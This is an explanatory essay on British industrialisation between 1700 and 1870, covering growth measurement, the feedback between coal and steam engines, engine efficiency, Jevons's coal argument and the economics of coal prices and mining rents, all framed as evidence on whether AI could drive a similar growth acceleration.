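# The Industrial Revolution as the first sustained economic growth, and what it implies for growth driven by AI

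## What sustained growth means, and what happened in Britain between 1700 and 1870

The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand production to machine production that began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Britain's economy, which had run on muscle, wood, wind and water, came to run on coal. Incomes also began to rise and, apart from interruptions, kept rising. The Bank of England's *How has growth changed over time?* estimates that world output per head grew by an average of about 0.01% a year for nearly three thousand years before 1750. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018) reports that yearly output per person worldwide ranged from about $450 to $700 (at 1990 prices) before the Industrial Revolution and was above $7,600 by 2008.

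Growth has sped up by a large factor at least once, but how far this supports the idea of a second acceleration, driven by AI, depends on what caused the first. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, regards AI as probably a general-purpose technology, one used throughout the economy like steam, electricity and computing, but expects its full effects to take time because the economy has to reorganise around it. A bolder argument is that AI could do research and build machines, including the machines it runs on, and that this feedback loop could push growth far above today's rate. The British case is much stronger evidence for the bolder argument if a similar loop drove Britain's acceleration. If it shows only that growth rates can change, it is weak evidence, because it would count equally in favour of any new technology.

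### The chronology

The usual account starts with coal. In 1709, at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire, Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke (coal baked to drive off its impurities) instead of charcoal, though most ironmasters kept using charcoal until after 1750. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine near Dudley, in the English Midlands, that burned coal to pump water out of a coal mine.

Cotton came next. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver make far more cloth. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, a machine with many spindles, in 1764, and Richard Arkwright opened his mill at Cromford in 1771. In 1769 James Watt patented the separate condenser, which condensed an engine's steam outside the main cylinder. The cylinder stayed hot between strokes, so the engine did the same work with much less coal. The Stockton and Darlington railway opened in 1825, largely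 to carry coal, and the Liverpool and Manchester followed in 1830. Machine industry had reached continental Europe and the United States by about 1840. According to *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022), the United States had passed Britain in output per head by the start of the twentieth century.

Arkwright's mill ran on water, and most factories adopted steam late. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam added much to productivity only after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. Cotton's rapid growth is likewise a poor guide to growth in the whole economy. British industry used about 52 million pounds of raw cotton in 1800 and 588 million in 1850, an increase of about 5% a year. Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking and Long Run Economic Performance*, estimate that output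 per head grew 0.79% a year between 1800 and 1870.

### Total output, output per head and productivity

Total output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for changes in prices. Most countries now publish it as real gross domestic product (GDP). Output per head is total output divided by the population. Productivity here means total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. It rises only when the same labour, machines and land produce more than before.

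Total output grew much faster than output per head in Britain because the population was growing. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* reports Crafts's estimates that total output grew by 0.69% a year in 1700–60 and output per head by 0.31%. The gap was wider a century later. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) fitted trend lines to yearly estimates for 1270 to 1913. Their trend growth rate for total output peaked at 2.27% a year in 1857, while their trend for output per head after 1822 is 1.03% a year. A writer can therefore make the Industrial Revolution look dramatic by quoting total output, or gradual by quoting output per head, without making a mistake.

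Output per head can also rise without productivity gains, if people work longer or use more machines. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) cites evidence that rising labour input contributed a good deal to British growth after 1770.

The choice of measure matters just as much in arguments about AI. Economists often reserve "explosive growth" for growth in total output of 30% a year or more. Britain's total output grew by less than 3% a year at its mid-Victorian peak. A large part of Britain's growth in total output accompanied population growth, whereas AI systems would add to the workforce without adding to the population, so total output and output per head would rise almost together.

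### Exponential, hyperbolic and additive growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by a constant percentage each year, additive when it rises by a constant amount, and hyperbolic when the percentage rate increases as the quantity grows. Philippon finds that American productivity has grown additively since the Second World War, rising each year by about 2.45% *of its 1947 level*. After about forty years, productivity has doubled but the yearly addition is the same, so the percentage growth rate has halved.

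In all these cases, the yearly increase in a quantity A equals c × A^φ, where c is a constant. When φ = 0, the increase is the same every year (additive growth). When φ = 1, the increase is proportional to A (exponential growth). When φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. In the table, A starts at 100 and initially grows at 1% a year.

| | Additive (φ = 0) | Exponential (φ = 1) | Hyperbolic (φ = 2) |
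|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 years | 150 | 164 | 200 |
| After 75 years | 175 | 211 | 400 |
| After 90 years | 190 | 245 | 1,000 |
| Growth rate in year 90 | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |
| First, second and third doubling take | 100, 200 and 400 years | 70 years each | 50, 25 and 12.5 years |

The hyperbolic column becomes infinite in year 100. No economy's output can become infinite, so a hyperbola can describe only a stretch of history. To look for hyperbolic growth in data, *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) plots the reciprocal of output (one divided by output), which falls along a straight line for a hyperbola of the kind in the table.

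At a constant growth rate, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage. Crafts and Mills estimate that output per head grew by 0.03% a year before 1663 (doubling in about 2,300 years), 0.84% from 1663 to 1707 (83 years), 0.27% from 1707 to 1822 (260 years), and 1.03% afterwards (68 years). The 2,300-year figure is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval around 0.03% runs from 0.00% to 0.06%, so the true doubling time could be 1,200 years, or there could have been no growth at all. The size of the British acceleration also depends on the baseline, since the estimated rate after 1822 is about 34 times the rate before 1663 but just under 4 times the rate from 1707 to 1822.

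At such low growth rates, the three curves are very hard to tell apart. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that separating an exponential from a straight line takes √(2nσ)/g years of data, where g is the growth rate, σ is the noise in the data, and n is the desired number of standard deviations between the two forecasts. With 1% noise, 2% growth and n = 2, that is ten years. At Britain's growth rate of 0.27%, it is 74 years, and estimates for the eighteenth century surely have more than 1% noise.

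### The Malthusian economy and the organic economy

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food. His argument depends on land being fixed, so that each extra worker adds less output than the last. The St. Louis Fed's *Fruit of the Boom* (2026) gives an example in which one worker on an acre produces one unit of food, a second adds half a unit, and a third adds a quarter. Average output per worker falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.58. If someone invents a better plough, everyone eats better for a while, but more children survive and more workers share the same land, until output per worker is back near its old level. The population is then larger but about as poor as before, so total output in a Malthusian economy can grow for centuries without lasting growth in output per head.

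The mechanism also works in reverse. From 1348, the Black Death killed nearly half the English population, leaving the survivors with more land each. Crafts and Mills find that output per head rose by about 40% and stayed at the higher level, while its trend growth rate remained 0.03%. On a strict Malthusian view, the population should have recovered and erased the gain. Their result depends on national accounts built from production estimates. As they acknowledge, the economic historian Gregory Clark used incomes instead and found people at the time of the Industrial Revolution no better off than 400 years earlier, as Malthus would have expected. It remains unclear how Malthusian England was in 1700.

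E. A. Wrigley, a historian of English population and energy, described a different limit. In what he called an organic economy, nearly all energy and most raw materials come from plants and animals. Food, horse feed, firewood, charcoal, wool and leather all require land, so an ironmaster who wants more charcoal needs more trees, which take land from grain or sheep. Even if the population doesn't grow, production is limited by how much sunlight plants can capture each year on the available land. Coal raises this limit because it stores energy from ancient forests and a pit takes up very little land. But coal doesn't by itself reduce births, so a country with plentiful coal and a fast-growing population could still have had flat wages.

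### Feedback loops

A feedback loop is a process whose output increases one of its own inputs. Many chains of invention look like feedback loops but aren't. Philippon gives the example of the microscope, which helps researchers find new molecules that improve health. This chain would be a loop only if the new molecules also helped make better microscopes.

A colliery that drains its workings with a coal-burning engine does have a loop, since burning coal lets it mine more coal. Whether the loop can sustain growth depends on how much each round returns. Suppose that one extra ton of coal, put back into the process, leads to r more tons in the next round. The total gain is then 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. In that case the process eventually dies out, after yielding two tons in total if r is 0.5, or ten if r is 0.9. The process continues without a further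 push from outside only if r is at least 1. If r is 1.1, the fiftieth round yields about 117 tons.

The relevant r is the return on the *next* ton of coal burned. An engine may raise a hundred tons for every ton it burns, but once the mine is drained, burning another ton raises nothing more. Extra coal then leads to more coal only if someone sinks another shaft and builds another engine, which takes iron, skilled mechanics, and buyers for the coal. Returns also tend to fall as the loop continues, because miners take the easy seams first.

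A feedback loop can continue indefinitely without producing exponential growth. If φ = 0.5 in the equation above, a higher level leads to a larger absolute increase each year, but the growth rate falls from 1% to 0.67% over a century. The growth rate stays constant only if φ = 1, and rises only if φ is greater than 1. Jones and colleagues interpret their results as implying that φ is close to zero for productivity in modern economies.

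### "First sustained exponential expansion"

Writers who treat Britain as a precedent often describe it in some such phrase, and each adjective is a separate claim.

Other economies had grown before the Industrial Revolution, so Britain's growth was the first sustained growth only if the earlier episodes fail some further test. Northern Italy may have reached fairly high incomes well before 1700, and output per head in the Netherlands also trends upward over the centuries in Broadberry and Wallis's long series. Broadberry notes that England's own output per head grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than it had after the Black Death or in the half-century after the Civil War.

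Scholars define "sustained" growth differently, which is one reason they disagree about when it began. The economist Simon Kuznets required output per head and population to rise together. Growth after the Black Death does not meet this definition, since it came from sharing the same land among fewer people, and neither does growth after 1650, when the population fell slightly. Broadberry and Wallis consider how often and how severely an economy shrinks. They calculate long-run growth as the share of years with growth times the average rise in those years, minus the share of years with decline times the average fall. For Britain, this gives 2.38 − 2.15 = 0.23% a year in 1700–50 and 1.85 − 1.05, or 0.79% after rounding, in 1800–70. Years of growth became more frequent but growth in them was slower, and the whole improvement came from rarer and smaller declines. The calculation does not explain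 why declines became rarer and smaller. One possible reason is that the economy depended less on the harvest, which would have reduced swings in both directions.

The claim that growth is exponential has the least evidence behind it so far. Philippon has no series for hours worked in Britain, so he uses output per head to estimate productivity. A set of straight lines fits his estimate better than a single exponential curve. On an index that equals 1 in 1890, productivity rises by 0.0014 a year from about 1650 and by 0.0058 a year from about 1830. The percentage growth rate therefore falls within each era, and the acceleration comes from the jump between eras. The evidence for such additive growth is strongest for the United States, and a later version of *Is Growth Additive?* limits its strong claim to that country. Even there, the data were not enough to distinguish additive from exponential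 growth before the 1960s. Philippon finds it hard to think of industries outside computer manufacturing where inventions feed back strongly enough to produce exponential growth. In services he considers it all but impossible "short of a true AI revolution".

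## Engine and mine records: how steam pumping and coal mining fed each other

### Why deep mines flooded

Rainwater seeps down and fills the gaps in the rock up to the water table. A pit on high ground can often drain through an adit, a tunnel that slopes out to a lower hillside. Once miners dig below the lowest outlet, they have to lift the water out. The work required is the weight of the water times the height of the lift, so a pit twice as deep needs twice the work even if no more water comes in. By the late seventeenth century, flooding kept British miners out of many deeper deposits.

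Many mines drove their pumps with horses walking in a circle. The engineer John Smeaton estimated that one horse could raise 23,000 lb of water one foot each minute. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, notes that attempts to lift water with more than 16 horses ran into technical problems that nobody could overcome. At Smeaton's rate, and ignoring friction, 16 horses could raise about 1,200 lb of water a minute from 300 feet. Pumping at that rate day and night would have required at least three teams, or about fifty horses, and enough farmland to feed them.

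Water power was another alternative to horses. From about 1540, miners in Saxony and Slovakia used water wheels to drive pumps through long lines of connected rods, and by 1600 they could drain mines 700 to 800 feet deep. Attempts to bring this system to Britain failed. Some historians think Britain took up steam so quickly because it lacked good water-driven pumps, while others point out that many British mines had no suitable stream nearby. Either way, steam had weaker competition in Britain than it would have in Saxony.

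### How the Newcomen engine worked

In 1698 Thomas Savery patented a steam pump that had no piston. Steam filled a vessel and condensed, and the vacuum sucked water up 20 to 30 feet. Fresh steam then pushed the water up about as far again. Deep mines had to raise water much farther, so they made little use of the pump.

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth in Devon, put a piston between the steam and the pump. His engine had a large beam that rocked like a seesaw. The pump rods hung from one end, and the piston hung from the other inside an upright cylinder with an open top.

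1. The heavy pump rods pulled their end of the beam down, which raised the piston. Steam at about atmospheric pressure flowed from the boiler into the cylinder below it.
2. A valve shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum.
3. The atmosphere pressed on the top of the piston and drove it down. The beam tipped, and the pump rods rose with their load of water.
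4. New steam entered and pushed the air and used water out through other valves, and the next stroke began.

The beam opened and closed the valves automatically, ten to twelve times a minute. Because atmospheric pressure drove the piston, the boiler did not have to hold high-pressure steam, which boilers of the time could not contain safely. Relying on atmospheric pressure also meant that the only simple way to get more power was to build a wider cylinder. The largest cylinder in Henry Beighton's 1721 table of engine proportions was 40 inches across, with a piston area of about 1,260 square inches. If losses left 10 lb of useful pressure on each square inch, the atmosphere pushed the piston down with a force of about 5.6 tons.

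The engine's main weakness was that it used a lot of fuel, because the cold spray chilled the cylinder at every stroke and the next charge of steam had to heat it up again. This hardly mattered at a colliery. The Roots of Progress' *The Newcomen steam engine* says the engines apparently burned small pieces of coal from the pithead that had little other use. The claim is hedged and comes from a popular account, but it fits Bottomley's description of the fuel at coal mines as essentially free.

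The locations of the early engines support the same conclusion. Newcomen probably built one at Wheal Vor, a Cornish tin mine, in 1710, two years before the engine near Dudley. But Cornwall had no coal of its own, and its mines did not begin to adopt the engine until the 1720s, after the Midlands coalfields had done so.

### Duty, and why collieries could afford to waste coal

Engineers measured an engine's fuel efficiency by its duty, the number of pounds of water it raised by one foot for each bushel of coal it burned. A bushel, a measure of volume, held about 84 lb of Newcastle coal. In 1769 Smeaton surveyed the Newcomen engines around Newcastle and found an average duty of 5.59 million. He then built a small experimental engine and changed one part at a time until he had the best proportions. The engine he built to these proportions in 1772 reached 9.45 million using the same operating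 principle as the earlier engines.

An example, purely illustrative, shows how little coal a colliery needed for pumping. Suppose a mine is 300 feet deep and pumps 8 tons of water for every ton of coal it raises. Eight tons is 17,920 lb, and lifting it 300 feet takes about 5.4 million foot-pounds. At a duty of 5 million the engine burns 1.075 bushels, or about 90 lb of coal, which is 4% of the ton. At a duty of 20 million it burns 1%. In general,

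share of coal burned = (tons of water per ton of coal × depth in feet × 84) ÷ duty.

The table applies this formula to the main types of engine. Its figures for coal per horsepower-hour (one horsepower for one hour) use a standard approximation, 170 divided by the duty in millions.

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Coal per horsepower-hour | Share of coal burned in the example mine |
|---|---|---|---|
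| Newcomen, average in 1769 | 5.6 | 30 lb | 3.6% |
| Newcomen, as improved by Smeaton, 1772 | 9.45 | 18 lb | 2.1% |
| Watt, early | 18 | 9 lb | 1.1% |
| Watt, established design | 26 | 6.5 lb | 0.8% |
| Cornish, about 1840 | 90 | 1.9 lb | 0.2% |

Even the average Newcomen engine left the owner more than 96% of the coal. With a duty of 5 million, the mine in the example would have to be about 7,400 feet deep before pumping used all the coal it produced. A much wetter mine, with 30 tons of water per ton of coal, would burn a substantial 15% of its coal at 300 feet but still have most of it left to sell. The engines' fuel use therefore did little to limit collieries, and owners had little reason to pay for a more efficient engine. Every improvement below the first row of the table saved the example mine less than 4% of its output, and much of that coal was hard to sell anyway.

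### Cornwall, where coal was dear

The tin and copper mines of Cornwall also flooded, but their coal came by sea from Wales. In 1779 Smeaton found that Cornwall's Newcomen engines had an average duty of 7.1 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal, compared with 5.59 million around Newcastle ten years earlier. Part of the gap may be due to the heavier Welsh bushel, which weighed about 94 lb. Per pound of coal, the Cornish engines were perhaps 13% better.

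James Watt's engine was a large improvement on Newcomen's. While repairing a model Newcomen engine at Glasgow University, Watt found that it could not both save fuel and produce full power. Keeping the cylinder hot saved steam, but some of the water sprayed in to condense it then boiled and spoiled the vacuum. The vacuum was good if the cylinder was cold, but this wasted fuel. The separate condenser, which he thought of in 1765, removed this tradeoff. He also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of air to push the piston down.

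Watt's first full-size engines did not run until 1776, partly because they needed a much more accurate cylinder, which John Wilkinson's boring mill of 1774 could make. Cornwall was the first big market. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal each engine saved compared with a Newcomen engine, so they earned most where coal was most expensive.

Coal prices affected the rest of the country in the same way. Between 1775 and 1800, builders built about six fewer Newcomen engines and three to four fewer Watt engines in a county with expensive coal than in an otherwise similar county with cheap coal. These estimates come from a regression on 84 counties, which cannot rule out every other difference between them, but they are consistent with the fact that Newcomen engines burned more coal than Watt engines for the same work. Colliery owners kept buying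 Newcomen engines long after Watt's more efficient design was available.

Parliament had extended Watt's patent to 1800, and it covered any engine with a separate condenser. After it expired, Cornish engineers began to share their engines' results. Around 1810, Joel Lean, a mine manager, began to publish *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly report on the district's pumping engines. For each engine it gave the number of strokes, recorded by a counter in a locked box, the coal burned and the resulting duty. Engineers could see which engines did best and copy them, and mine owners could see which engineers to hire. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) treats the Cornish engine as a case of collective invention, in which competitors improve a technology by sharing their results instead of guarding them.

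Between 1810 and 1840, duty in Cornwall rose from around 20 million to around 90 million. (The starting figure is below Watt's best because many engines had deteriorated after Boulton and Watt left the county.) Engineers raised the steam pressure and shut off the supply early in each stroke, so that the steam already in the cylinder finished the stroke by expanding.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the sharing. Engines elsewhere were much less efficient, but other districts had neither a *Reporter* nor Cornwall's high coal prices, so comparing regions cannot separate the two effects. Mines also chose whether to take part, and owners of poor engines had less reason to join.

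High-pressure engines were also slow to spread beyond Cornwall. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that they made economic sense in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s, decades after Arthur Woolf had pioneered them in Cornish mines. Mill owners could learn from open publication what was possible, but they still needed a boiler that suited them.

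Coal mining explains only part of how the steam engine improved. Coal mines gave the engine its first large market and kept engine builders in work for sixty years, but most of the pressure to make it efficient came from mines that produced no coal.

### Coal output, engines and horsepower from 1700 to 1870

The historian Michael Flinn made the standard estimates of British coal output before 1830, and official mineral statistics cover 1870. Crafts relies on estimates of steam and water power that the historian John Kanefsky published in 1979.

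| Year | Coal output (million tons) | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 3 | 0 | no estimate |
| 1750 | 5 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 1760 | no estimate | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | 15 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | 30 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1870 | 110 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |

Coal output grew by about 1.1% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 2.1% in the second half, 2.3% from 1800 to 1830 and 3.2% from 1830 to 1870. A strengthening feedback loop would make growth speed up like this as output rose, but so would growing demand from outside the industry. Steam horsepower grew by about 5% a year from 1760 to 1830 and by more than 6% a year after that.

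Engine builders had put up about a hundred Newcomen engines by 1733, when the patent covering them expired. Kanefsky's *Steam Engine Building in the Eighteenth Century* lists over 2,500 engines for the whole century, plus more than 200 possible ones. Fewer than 500 of the engines were Boulton and Watt engines. The count has risen as historians have searched more archives. John Harris estimated 1,330 in 1967, and Kanefsky and John Robey had found just over 2,000 by 1980.

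The list has large gaps. For 38% of the engines, the only date is that of the first report, which for an early colliery engine could be many years after it started work. Kanefsky has dimensions for fewer than half of the engines by makers other than Boulton and Watt, and he considers horsepower figures for the period to be of limited value. His *Explanation of the Database* (2024) also warns that the list records engines built, not engines in use, so an engine that ran for fifty years counts the same as one that failed after a month.

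The nineteenth-century figures are even less certain. Until 1860, the government's factory returns covered only textile mills. In Suffolk, a farming county without mines, the 1850 return recorded 17 horsepower of steam, while Bottomley found 697 by searching newspapers, directories and makers' registers. For 1870, he found nearly three times the official figure. Extrapolating from Suffolk, he estimates that the United Kingdom had 3.3 million steam horsepower in 1870, 60% more than Kanefsky's total.

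Bottomley considers this a cautious estimate, since Suffolk was one of only eight English counties to make a full return. But Suffolk's engines were mostly small and scattered, and inspectors may have missed fewer of the big mill engines in Lancashire, so the true national figure could lie between the two figures.

A change of units also exaggerates the rise. The 1800 estimate is in nominal horsepower, which engineers calculated from cylinder size, while the 1870 estimate is in indicated horsepower, which reflects the power actually produced. Old low-pressure engines delivered about one and a half times their nominal rating. Adjusted for this difference, steam power grew about fortyfold between 1800 and 1870 instead of sixtyfold.

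### The loop, link by link

The argument for a feedback loop is that pumps let miners reach deeper seams and raise more coal. Cheap coal lowers the price of iron, which is used to build better engines. Iron and engines also make railways possible, and railways carry coal to new customers, whose purchases pay for deeper mines. The evidence for some of these links is much stronger than for others.

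By 1733, miners were using Newcomen engines to drain coal pits in Staffordshire, Warwickshire, Northumberland and Durham. In 1870 coal mines had 500,000 steam horsepower, about a quarter of Kanefsky's national total, although some of it wound coal up the shaft instead of pumping. It is harder to measure how much extra coal the drainage made possible, because the engine lists do not include the depth and output of individual pits before and after each engine arrived. The limit of 16 horses is good reason to think that the deepest and wettest pits could not have worked without steam, but it cannot be used to estimate how much of the nation's coal came from them.

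Coal certainly fueled steam engines in return, but at first they burned only a small share of it. If every steam engine in Britain in 1760 had run day and night all year at 30 lb of coal per horsepower-hour, they would have burned about 590,000 tons, roughly a tenth of the country's coal. The true share must have been lower. The rest went to hearths, breweries, brick kilns and other users of heat, and Bottomley notes that coal was already the main fuel in a growing range of such trades by 1600. Most of the demand that paid for deeper mines therefore came from users other than steam engines. By 1870, engines burned about 5 lb per horsepower-hour, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 40 million tons, over a third of output. Engines' share of coal use had grown much larger, but long after coal output had begun to accelerate.

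Iron provides the best-documented connection. The first Newcomen cylinders were brass. In the early 1720s the Coalbrookdale ironworks, where Abraham Darby had first smelted iron with coke, began casting them in iron, which was cheaper and allowed larger engines. Coalbrookdale's records of the cylinders it made survive for much of the period up to 1748. From the 1740s, Shropshire ironworks used Newcomen engines to help blow air into their coke furnaces when drought stopped the water wheels. Coal, iron and engines therefore supplied one another within a few miles.

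This local loop may have mattered little to the iron trade. Bottomley reports that the historian Nick von Tunzelmann studied several links between steam and industry, including the engine makers' demand for iron, and regarded all of them before 1847 as "minor foreshadowings" of what came later. Four ironworks supplied all of Britain's cast-iron cylinders until the early 1780s, which also suggests a small market.

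Canals spread coal more widely but owed little to steam, since labourers dug them by hand and horses pulled the boats. Crafts points out that canals helped Birmingham and Manchester become great industrial centres before the railways arrived.

Railways are more closely connected to the mines. Lienhard observes that mines had moved coal and ore on tramways for decades when Richard Trevithick built a steam locomotive in 1804. Trevithick's engines used high-pressure steam and released it into the air, so they needed no condenser or beam and were small enough to move. They also burned about 25% more coal than Watt's, according to Nuvolari in *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800–1850*. This was easier to accept on a coalfield, where extra fuel cost little.

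The clearest evidence that cheaper transport led to more engines comes from Suffolk, where steam was rare until the late 1830s. Ipswich opened the country's largest wet dock in 1842, coastal shipping became more productive, and the local price of coal fell towards the pithead price. Steam horsepower in the county then doubled every six or seven years until at least 1870. Bottomley argues that cheaper coal was the reason, since the growth began before high-pressure engines became common in industry. However, the coal arrived mainly by sea, and even in the early 1860s railways delivered barely 30% of London's coal. The evidence is also only a match in timing within one county, and Ipswich's own growth could have contributed to both the dock and the engines.

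Steam pumping and coal mining did feed each other, but the loop also needed household demand for heat, hand-dug canals, coastal ships and the Cornish engineers.

### Jevons and *The Coal Question*

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons, in *The Coal Question*, called coal "the mainspring of modern material civilization" and asked how long Britain's supply could support its growth. He wrote that the mines were "literally inexhaustible", but that miners would have to go deeper and coal would become expensive. Britain would then lose its advantage over countries whose coal lay nearer the surface.

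Jevons projected British coal output forward from 84 million tons in 1861 at the recent growth rate of 3.5% a year, which gave 2,607 million tons in 1961. He considered that figure impossible and concluded that growth would have to slow within a century. British output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913.

Jevons thought that more efficient engines would increase coal use, though many of his contemporaries hoped they would save coal. An engine that does the same work with half the fuel makes that work cheaper, so people want more of it. If they want more than twice as much, total coal use rises. He pointed out that Savery's engine had burned hardly any of the nation's coal because it was so wasteful that few people could afford to run it. In Scottish ironmaking, another of his examples, coal use per ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863, while the industry's total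 coal use rose about tenfold. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) describes this argument, now known as the Jevons paradox, as one of the pioneering insights of ecological economics.

The horsepower figures are consistent with his claim. Between 1760 and 1870, the coal that a typical engine burned per horsepower-hour fell from about 30 lb to about 5 lb, while steam horsepower rose about four hundredfold. If the engines ran for similar hours, their total coal use rose nearly seventyfold. But this does not prove that greater efficiency caused the increase. The population also grew, textile production moved into factories, and transport made coal cheaper far from the mines. Some of those engines would have been built even if fuel efficiency had not improved.

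Jevons's account describes two opposing loops. Efficiency makes steam cheaper, which raises demand for coal and pays for more mines and engines. But as miners remove coal, what remains is deeper and more expensive to mine. The first effect was stronger from 1700 to 1870, and Jevons expected the second to overtake it before long. Looking back in 1936, John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated". Jevons was right that exponential growth in coal would stop, but he expected little from possible substitutes and underestimated how far other fuels and better technology would reduce the economy's dependence on British coal.

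### What engine counts leave open

Coal output and steam power rose together, but growing towns' demand for fuel would have raised both even if neither had affected the other. A fall in the cost of engines for reasons unrelated to coal would help isolate their effect. The expiry of the Newcomen patent in 1733 comes close, because it ended the fees of up to £350 a year that the patent's owners had charged mines. Coal output grew faster after 1750 than before, but so did the population, which would also have raised demand for coal.

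Horsepower totals also don't show how much an engine was worth to its owner. An engine that opened an otherwise unreachable seam can add the same number to the national total as one that replaced a serviceable water wheel. Water power was cheaper than steam throughout both centuries, according to *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, although the best engines had made the difference trivial by the 1840s. A mill beside a fast river gained little from an engine. In 1858, by contrast, the town of Bury St Edmunds learned that its river had too little fall to raise its water supply, and it bought a steam engine of about 8 horsepower.

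Steam's share of the capital stock is also a poor guide to its importance. Crafts calculates that steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock in 1830, but a small input can still be important if nothing else can do its job. To judge whether steam was such an input, a historian needs to know what coal would have cost without it. If pumping made up a tenth of the cost of coal at the pithead, for example, an engine that halved the cost of pumping would have made coal only 5% cheaper.

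## Prices, rents and growth accounting: how much coal and steam added to growth

Economic historians disagree about how much coal mattered to British growth. Some think industrialisation would have stalled without it, while others calculate that the country would have grown almost as fast. Both sides rely mostly on the prices people paid for coal at the mine and in distant towns, for firewood, for labour, and for the right to dig under someone else's land.

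### Coal in place of land

Wrigley's argument that coal freed the economy from the limits of land rests on quantities of energy. *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, an early draft of an article Clark and Jacks published in 2007, estimates that an acre of managed English woodland yields about as much heat each year as 0.87 tons of coal. At that rate, the 3 million tons of coal that British miners produced in 1700 supplied as much heat as 3.4 million acres of woodland. The 15 million tons produced in 1800 matched 17 million acres, and the 30 million tons produced in 1830 matched 34 million acres, more than the area of England.

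The historian Kenneth Pomeranz uses a similar argument to explain why Britain industrialised before China. China had coal too, but much of it lay in the north-west, far from the main population centres.

*England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* (Soft Machines) uses Wrigley's figures to calculate that English coal use grew by about 1.7% a year from 1560 to 1800, doubling roughly every 41 years, and overtook firewood early in the seventeenth century. Coal use had been growing for 150 years when Newcomen built his engine near Dudley, so steam pumping cannot have started that growth. Even with plentiful coal, output per head grew only slowly until the 1820s, so while coal may have removed a limit on economic growth, something else must have driven it.

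### Cheap coal and high wages

The economic historian Robert Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that Britain mechanised first because its wages were high and its coal was cheap. A machine that replaces labour with fuel pays only if the wages it saves exceed the cost of the coal and the machine.

Suppose an engine saves 1,000 days of labour a year, burns 100 tons of coal, and costs £20 a year in interest and repairs. At a wage of one shilling (a twentieth of a pound) a day, it saves £50 a year. *The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842* (Allen 2023) reports that coal cost 5 shillings a ton in Newcastle around 1695 and 24 shillings in Norwich. The engine would therefore cost £45 a year to run in Newcastle, £5 less than it saves, but £140 in Norwich. If wages were half as high, it would lose money even in Newcastle.

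Allen applied the same reasoning to the spinning jenny. People worked it by hand, so only wages and the price of the machine mattered. He calculated that a jenny earned its owner a return of about 38% a year in Britain and 2.5% in France. But in 2019 the historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider reported that hand spinners, mostly women and children, earned much less than Allen had assumed, which would have made the jenny less profitable.

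The argument is stronger for steam, because early engines clustered where coal was cheap. Allen adds that engineers improved the machines once they were in use, until they were profitable even where wages were lower and fuel was more expensive. If he is right, cheap coal mattered most at the start and much less by the time of the Cornish engine, which did the same work as early engines with about a sixteenth of the coal.

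### What rents reveal about mining

Coal output in north-east England rose twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s, while the price at Newcastle rose only moderately relative to other prices. New technology may have held down the cost of digging deeper. Alternatively, deeper coal may never have been much more expensive to mine, and miners could have raised far more of it in 1740 if there had been demand. Pithead prices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

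In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, Clark and Jacks (2007) used the rents that mine operators paid to landowners to choose between them. A landowner can lease a seam now or leave the coal in the ground. Suppose shallow coal costs 4.5 shillings a ton to raise and sells for 4.8, which leaves 0.3 shillings for the landowner. If he expects miners to need seams costing 9 shillings a ton in twenty years, he should also expect the price to reach 9 shillings. His shallow coal would then earn him 4.5 shillings a ton. At 4.5% interest, 0.3 shillings grows to only 0.72 in twenty years, so he would do better to wait. Owners would hold back their coal until current rents rose to about 1.9 shillings a ton, which would grow to 4.5 over the same period.

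Actual rents were far lower. In the draft, Clark and Jacks found that rents in more than 200 north-eastern leases averaged about 10% of the pithead price and never exceeded 30%. In the 1740s the average was 0.32 shillings a ton. Their simulation of a coalfield with steeply rising costs gave rents about ten times as high. They also point out that the Grand Allies, a group of coal owners, paid £300 a year from 1734 to 1776 to keep a single colliery near the Tyne closed. Its owner would not have needed the payment if he had expected to gain from waiting to mine the coal.

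They conclude that the cost of extraction rose slowly, which lets them estimate productivity by comparing the price of coal with the cost of the inputs. If wages, timber and fodder double in price while coal does not, mines must be producing more coal from the same inputs. Between the 1740s and the 1860s, input costs rose by a factor of 2.46 and the pithead price by a factor of 2.29, so productivity rose by about 7%. Measured from the 1760s, when their index was lowest, the gain is 18%. They put productivity growth at 0.10% a year, compared with 3.1% in cotton textiles.

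The breakdown of mining costs helps explain why steam made so little difference. Miners' wages made up about 42% of the total, and men still cut the coal by hand. Coal burned for pumping and free coal for miners together made up only about 6%.

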